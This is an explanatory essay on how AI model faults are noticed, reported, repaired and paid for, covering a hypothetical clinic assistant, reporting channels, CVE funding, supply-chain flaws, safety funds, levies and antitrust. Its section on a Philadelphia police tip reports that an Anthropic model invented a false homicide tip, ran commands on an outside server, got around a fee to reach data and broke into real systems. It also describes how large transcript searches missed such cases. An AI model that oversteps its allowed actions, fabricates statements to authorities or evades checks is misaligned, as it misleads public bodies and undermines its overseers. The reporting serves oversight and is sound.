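Only the developer can retrain a closed model, and it pays for the retraining and all the retesting. It wants to keep its paying customers, so it will probably repair an ordinary fault it knows about. If it refuses, each application firm has to build its own filter or change supplier.

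A closed model does best at getting the repair to every copy, because the developer replaces the running model and all 50 products change at once. Some developers let customers stay on a dated version, and they must also withdraw that version or those customers will keep the fault. The application firms pay to retest their products.

The developer can write to the 50 firms, but only the firms and their clinics can find the patients. Suppose a firm searches its recordings for callers who mentioned a leg, and the search flags 1% of calls. At three minutes each, one person could check the past week's flagged calls in a little over two hours. Checking a whole year's would take 120 hours and find two or three patients. For a blood clot, only the recent callers can still benefit medically. Telling the others mostly lets them or their families claim compensation, so the firm has a good reason not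 to look for them. An insurance policy like Cowbell's could pay for some of the search.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic took more than two months to find a fault in Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it had trained the model, written its instructions, run it and kept the records. It had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, leaving the name and contact fields empty. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

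ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, when it had finished its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, which never reached the detectives, and then found it marked as spam in the website's records.

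Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some where Claude ran commands on an outside server or got around a fee to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The police tip resulted partly from a fault in the instructions, which told Claude not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

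Anthropic could make most of the repairs centrally. It built tools that blocked all the reported behaviours in tests, and it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It is also changing how it trains its models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Noticing the fault took the longest, and an earlier investigation suggests why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, and came across it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

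Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that matched. The search found no further incidents as serious as the first four. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. Even a very large search may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

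The police had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent checks.

If a small company had run the same experiment on a downloaded model, the developer would have had no record of it, and the only transcript would have been on the company's own machine. The police would have had an anonymous tip marked as spam, with no obvious sign that software had written it. Nobody would have found out unless the company kept the transcript, searched it and admitted what had happened, and it probably would have done none of these. A large company that ran an open-weight model could search its records as Anthropic did, but the developer and the model's other users would learn what it found only if it chose to report it.

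### Where a report can go

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, so a clinic's receptionist is unlikely to know about them either.

Four of the 12 forms belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each accepts reports only about its own company's systems. Three of these cover only vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Nobody attacked the clinic's assistant, so its bad advice would fit best on the fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content. The 12 forms range in length from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one run by MITRE, an American non-profit.

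Even a completed form may lack information the developer needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a fault, they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. The clinic couldn't supply the rest without the application firm's help.

Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, accept reports about any company's system. Readers can use them to see when the same failure has happened more than once, but the databases can't force anyone to fix it. Three of the four public databases in the comparison don't coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly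 have the same fault. A researcher who wants every affected company to know therefore has to submit a separate form to each one.

FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, uses a single form with six required questions. The person reporting can send the completed report to any number of developers, agencies and databases at once. The tool accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not an attacker is involved, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that would send reports to subscribers by model. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Hosts and application firms could also subscribe, which would be especially useful for open-weight models because nobody has a list of the firms that use them.

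Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They leave the problem of faults that spread through fine-tuning for future work. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, while most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Making reports easier to send also doesn't give the recipients more time to read them, as curl's maintainers discovered.

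### The week the CVE catalogue nearly stopped

Software security already has a shared reporting system, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that companies using different tools can tell when they mean the same one. MITRE runs the catalogue under contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and in April 2025 that contract came within hours of lapsing.

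On 15 April MITRE confirmed that the funding would lapse the next day. It said the website would stay up but would list no new flaws after 16 April (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database*, 2025). It also warned of damage to national databases, security tools and incident response. CISA extended the contract late on 15 April (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The extension lasted 11 months, according to Government Technology. The same week, a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, announced its launch to give the catalogue a longer-term home.

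CISA disputes that money was the problem and blames a "contract administration issue", which it says it resolved before the contract lapsed. Even if that is right, a delay in one agency's paperwork could have stopped a service that security teams worldwide rely on. The catalogue's users had relied on a single government to fund it, much as websites had relied on a handful of programmers to maintain OpenSSL.

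CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. Reporting of AI faults is at a much earlier stage. A model that misses blood clots doesn't have a software vulnerability in the usual sense, so it wouldn't normally get a CVE number, and the 50 application firms would have no common name for their problem.

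### The six steps with an open-weight model

If the 50 firms use an open-weight model instead, the developer drops out of most of the steps.

| Step | Who can act | Who bears the cost | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | The application firm or the clinic | Whoever looks | The fault stays hidden, because the developer has no calls to search |
| Tracing it | The application firm, or a researcher with the weights and the call | Whoever does the tests | Each firm treats the fault as its own |
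| Reporting it | The application firm, clinic or researcher | Whoever reports | Other firms keep using the faulty version |
| Making a repair | The developer, or anyone who can afford the training | Whoever does the training | Each firm needs its own filter |
| Getting it to every copy | Each host and each firm that runs its own copy | Those firms, and any that must test again | Old copies keep giving the wrong answer |
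| Telling patients | The application firm and the clinic | The application firm and the clinic | Patients don't find out |

Open weights make a fault easier to trace, because an application firm can replay the faulty call on both its own version and the developer's original, and outside researchers can check the result. The firm also doesn't have to wait for the developer to fix the fault, which matters if the developer has gone out of business or lost interest in an old model.

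Delivering a repair is much harder than making one, as it was for Android patches. Suppose the developer publishes a perfect repair, and 40 of the 50 firms using the model install it. The other ten will still give two dangerous answers a month between them for as long as they use the old version.

There seem to be no public figures on how long hosts keep serving old versions. Hosts have a commercial reason to keep them, because application firms like to stay on a version they have tested. A host that withdrew an old version might lose those customers to one that kept it. It could warn them and set a date for the change, but it would have to deal with the complaints, while patients would get most of the benefit.

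### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Many firms build on models that somebody else has fine-tuned, so a fault can reach beyond the original developer's users. The best figures concern security flaws in model files. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. Some, for example, use a file format that can run hidden code when a program loads the model.

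Despite the public warnings, open-source projects on GitHub referred to 3,757 of these models (22.1%), in over 21,000 places. Nguyen and colleagues also found that 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face used the flagged models, and that other people had fine-tuned 419 models from them. In the recurring code patterns they analysed, they found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

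For example, one small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative has more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 projects refer to it. People have fine-tuned 24 other models from it, only some of which inherited the unsafe file format. It also runs in 82 public applications.

These numbers don't measure how many people came to harm. A flag marks a risk, a project may refer to a model without ever running it, and some of the references may be older than the warning. But security flaws of this kind should be the easy case, because a scanner can find many of them by examining the file. No scanner can tell from a file of weights that a model will miss a blood clot. Someone has to test the model for that fault, and then test each of its derivatives, since fine-tuning may have removed the fault or made it worse.

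A firm that reuses a fine-tuned model often lacks the information to judge whether the model has the fault. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines models of one to two billion parameters from Hugging Face and points out that suppliers often describe their training incompletely. The firm then has to decide whether to use the model as it is, reject it or patch it. The paper proposes a safety patch that a firm can add to a fine-tuned model without retraining it. If such patches work on larger models, they would make the repair cheaper, but each firm would still have to find out that it needed one and install it.

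### The steps that no firm is paid to perform

Customers pay for some of this work. A clinic expects its supplier to correct an assistant that has just given bad advice, and the developer of a closed model repairs known faults to keep its customers. For ordinary faults in a closed model, customers' payments cover repairing the fault, delivering the repair, and much of the tracing.

No customer pays a firm to search its records for harm that nobody has complained about. The first firm to find a fault earns nothing by telling its competitors or the makers of other models built from the same weights. With open-weight models, nobody is paid to maintain a version after its developer stops supporting it, to find every host and derivative model that still has the fault, or to persuade the people running them to install the repair.

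Nobody is paid to find the patients either, whichever kind of model the clinic uses. In the example, the 50 firms would need about 115 hours in total to check the past week's calls, and they would expect to find two or three people with an untreated clot. The firms would be paying to discover their own potential liabilities, and a firm that had already corrected its assistant could truthfully tell its customers that the problem was solved.

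## Ways of paying for safety jointly

When no customer pays for safety work, firms have to share the cost or somebody outside the supply chain has to bear it. Open-source software has relied on joint funds for years, but the money has usually come after a disaster. Five arrangements could fund AI safety, and they differ most in who can refuse to pay.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Work it suits best | Who can escape | When AI profits fall |
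|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | Firms that choose to join | Research, shared tests and tools | Any firm | Members can stop giving |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and rich donors | Research that no customer wants | Every firm in the supply chain | Gifts shrink if the donors own AI shares |
| Public institute | Mostly taxpayers | Research and testing | Closed developers that refuse early access | Funding continues if the government still wants it |
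| Compulsory levy | Firms that sell whatever the law taxes | Anything the law names, including incident response | Firms outside the tax or the country | A levy on profit vanishes, while one on use continues |
| Purchasing condition | The supplier, then the buyer through the price | Testing and incident response for one product | Firms that don't sell to that buyer | It lasts as long as firms want the contract |

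### Voluntary funds

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its AI Safety Fund gives grants to outside researchers and has $12 million in total, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about that much every hour in the third quarter of 2026. Four of the six companies, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn contributed to the fund.

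The fund is small, but it pays for work that customers don't. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Developers and regulators can use them to check whether a model would help with dangerous experiments. Another grantee is preparing about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. The 11 projects in the second round came from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

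The AI Safety Fund's two rounds cost about $4 million and $5.2 million, so less than $3 million is left. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, that money is reserved for narrow, urgent projects. The Forum's members have no obligation to refill the fund. The fund has continued despite the closure of its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025.

ROOST, a non-profit that builds free online safety tools, raised more than twice as much. It started in February 2025 with over $27 million for its first four years, from backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and foundations. Its tools help websites find and remove material such as images of child abuse. Discord and Roblox would have to do that anyway, so sharing the tools saves them money, whereas a test for virus research does not. Two funds are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference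 fits the theory of free-riding.

### Philanthropy

Foundations can pay for research that might embarrass a developer, since they have no model to sell. In *Grantmaking*, the research non-profit FAR.AI describes a programme funded by a $12 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The grant is as large as the whole AI Safety Fund. But FAR.AI considers only researchers whom experts have nominated, because it has too few qualified people to assess more applications, a shortage the curl project also had.

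Some of the larger gifts go mainly to concerns other than safety. Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy*, reports that ten foundations announced more than $18 million of grants in May. The pooled fund is meant to shape AI for the public good, and its plans include $3 million for a programme on AI and civic life. Very little of the money may reach anyone who tests models.

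Some philanthropic money comes from the AI market itself. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. In a single quarter, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, more than 160 times the size of the AI Safety Fund, though the employees may give to causes unrelated to AI. If models became a commodity and AI shares fell, these gifts would shrink at the same time as the developers' own safety budgets.

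### Public institutes

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models and does its own research. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year. It also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute puts the project's total funding at £27 million, up from just over £15 million at its launch in July 2025. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS are also partners. The institute has named the first 60 grantees. A company that gives through a public body is less able to steer the research towards its own products, but it can still decide not to give again.

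The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have agreed to let the center evaluate early versions of their models before release. Access to closed models depends on such agreements. The center can test open-weight models without permission. It tested DeepSeek's in 2025, but by then anyone could download it.

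These institutes can study dangers that customers ignore. A fall in token prices doesn't cut their budgets, though a change of government might. They do little of the incident response that the clinic's patients need, because they don't run the phone assistants or hold the recordings.

### A tax on every barrel

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Congress had created an Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund three years earlier but authorised the tax to fill it only after the spill. Refineries paid 5 cents on each barrel of crude oil, and importers paid the same on petroleum products. The rate reached 9 cents in 2017. American refineries process about 16 million barrels a day, so at 9 cents a barrel they would pay roughly $525 million a year.

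The Coast Guard can use the fund to start cleaning up a spill at once, even if nobody knows whose oil it is. People who have suffered losses can claim from the fund if the polluter doesn't pay. The government then tries to recover the money from the polluter. This gives companies a reason to be careful, which the tax alone doesn't, because a refinery pays 9 cents a barrel whether or not its tankers leak.

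An AI fund on this model would help most where liability fails. If someone strips the safeguards from an open model and sells access under a false name, an injured patient has nobody to sue. A fund could compensate her first and look for the culprit afterwards. It could also pay to find the patients affected by a fault. The search of one week's calls at 50 application firms would take about 115 hours, or roughly $7,000 at $60 an hour. The law would also have to require the firms to open their records, since funding the search wouldn't give anyone access to them.

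The tax has been less dependable than the fund's purpose requires. Congress let it lapse for all of 2019, and an extension passed in December 2020 ran only to the end of 2025. A levy protects safety spending from competition between firms, but politicians still have to renew it.

### What an AI levy would reach

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of roughly $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 1% levy on that revenue would have raised about $270 million, more than 22 times the AI Safety Fund's total since 2023. Anthropic would have owed about $170 million and OpenAI about $100 million. The levy would have increased Anthropic's operating loss from $567 million to about $737 million. A levy on profit would have raised nothing, because both companies had operating losses.

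A levy on developers' revenue from models would run short as models became commodities, because some developers give their models away and others cut prices. Suppose customers spend $100 million on a closed model, and its developer pays a levy of $1 million. The customers then switch to an equally capable open-weight model, which several hosts run for a total of $60 million. The levy falls to zero because the open model's developer has no sales to tax, even though customers use AI as much as before. Price cuts have a similar effect even if everyone stays with closed models. After a 90% cut, like that on OpenAI's cheapest tier in 2026, usage has to rise tenfold before the levy raises as much as before.

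A 1% levy on hosting would still raise $600,000 in this example, no matter who trained the model. It would miss firms that run a downloaded model on their own machines. It would also miss foreign hosts, unless the customer's country taxed the purchase, as many countries already do with imported digital services. A company such as Google, which runs its own models inside its own products, doesn't sell that hosting separately, so the tax authority would have to estimate its value.

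A tax on chips would also reach private machines. Nvidia's revenue in roughly the same quarter was $115.8 billion, so a levy of about 0.23% on its sales would have raised the same $270 million. A fair levy would have to cover rival chip makers too. It would also tax chips used for work unrelated to foundation models, and it would miss every chip already in use. Chip sales depend on how much companies are investing, so the levy could raise very little in a slump while millions of people kept using the old models.

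The closest equivalent to the oil tax would be a charge for each hour a chip runs. One cent an hour on a million chips running all year would raise about $88 million. The revenue wouldn't depend on prices or profits, and it would rise with the amount of AI in use. Data centres would have to meter their chips, which large cloud providers already do to bill customers. Small private owners could easily cheat.

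How a government spends the levy matters as much as what it taxes. Tsoy's model implies that a subsidy has no effect if the firm receiving it wouldn't have done the next piece of safety work anyway. Money for filters might go to hosts, while money to retrain an abandoned open-weight model would have to go to whoever could do the training.

### Conditions that large buyers set

A large buyer can refuse to buy an unsafe product. American government rules on encryption already bring OpenSSL paying customers. Since 2014 the British government has required many suppliers that handle personal data to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic computer security.

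Suppose a health service buys phone assistants for 6,000 surgeries at $500 a month each, or $36 million a year. It could require every supplier to pass a shared test of emergency calls, name the model version it uses, report faults, and search its recent calls whenever a serious fault appears. A supplier hoping to win a tenth of the business, worth $3.6 million a year, would gladly pay $50,000 for the tests. The contract would then cover several steps of incident response that no customer pays for now. Thin margins wouldn't prevent this, because every bidder would face the same requirements and could include the cost in its bid.

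The condition protects only the people that buyer serves and anyone else who uses the same product. A health service could also insist on models whose developers publish tests for biological weapons, which would give open-weight developers some reason to run those tests.

Buyers can also press developers to loosen safety restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models.

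### When rivals police each other

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, who include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades privately with the heads of all the companies. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised management to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

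Nuclear firms do this partly because they pay for one another's accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, a damaged plant's own insurance covers about the first $500 million of claims. Beyond that, every owner in the country can owe up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, roughly $15 billion altogether. The plants also insure their property through a shared company, which considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The regulator could also shut down other plants of the same type after a bad accident.

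AI developers share only the last kind of loss. An epidemic traced to one model could bring strict rules for all of them. After an ordinary failure, though, a developer's rivals may gain its customers. American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies, so they seldom competed for customers. They could often recover INPO's costs through their customers' bills, but a developer that sells at cost can't pass on its safety spending this way.

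Developers could choose to share losses. Suppose the six companies in the White House accord each promised to pay $1 billion if any of them caused a catastrophe. If one company had a 2% chance of causing one each year, and better safeguards would halve that chance, each of the other five would save an expected $10 million a year. Their combined savings of $50 million would pay for many inspections. The companies have made no such agreement, and a pool of $6 billion would cover only a small part of the damage from an epidemic.

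Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and that the authority is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA charges its members fees, partly in proportion to their revenue, and a government agency supervises it. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can't carry on its business. But the new authority would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A developer that disliked its inspections could leave and go on selling models.

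### What the White House accord commits firms to

On 29 September 2026 Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the accord at the White House. The accord commits them to safety tasks but does not set how much money or what share of revenue they must spend on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors what its models can do, including whether they could help with biological or chemical attacks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and a committee of independent directors receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

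These steps all cost money, but a company could do them well or cheaply. Signatories can leave the accord without penalty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The two-page text leaves open whether the steps will later become law.

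The accord mainly commits its signatories to testing and correcting their own models. None of its four layers requires them to contribute to research that rivals can use. The accord also doesn't cover the Chinese developers of most leading open-weight models, or the hosts that run those models. As Gan points out, it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find, so a clinic choosing between models would learn nothing from the audits.

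The race between developers would weaken even a strict rule on safety spending. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, so a spending rule may need a rule on development speed to go with it.

### What competition law allows

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output are illegal under American law, usually regardless of motive. Courts judge most other joint projects by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason.

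A safety agreement between firms that sell a commodity can easily break antitrust law. Suppose three developers sell a million tokens for $1, which is what they cost to serve. None can add a cent to pay for safety, because the other two would undercut it. If all three agreed to charge $1.01 and spend the extra cent on safety, they could all afford the work, but they would be fixing prices. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous designs. The court held that the law does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful.

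*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) sorts the legal risks into limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive business information. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold could count as a limit on output. Testing one another's models or pooling computing power for safety research should be much easier to defend. But the risk of a lawsuit can deter companies even from projects that are probably legal. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, but at the end of that year the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in place since 2000.

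Felstead proposes clearer guidance and new laws based on existing ones. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standards work. If the partners notify the government, the Act also limits their liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages normally available in antitrust cases. A 2015 law gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress could write a similar exemption for AI faults. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

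AI developers already share some safety information without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared collections of jailbreaks, under procedures designed to comply with antitrust law, and plan to try including other frontier developers. This could help prevent misuse, but the agreement doesn't cover errors such as a model mistaking a blood clot for a muscle strain.

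Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also used the Forum to share information about rivals that copy their models by distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Stopping this copying would protect the prices they can charge, so an exemption for anything that companies call safety would be too broad. A narrower one could cover test results, incident reports and joint research but exclude prices, customers and release dates.

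The current administration seems unlikely to challenge such cooperation. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But state attorneys general and customers can also sue, and a later administration may take a different view.

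A levy avoids price fixing. If the law adds a cent to every developer's costs, all three can charge $1.01 without agreeing on a price, and a developer that has no interest in safety pays the same as the others.
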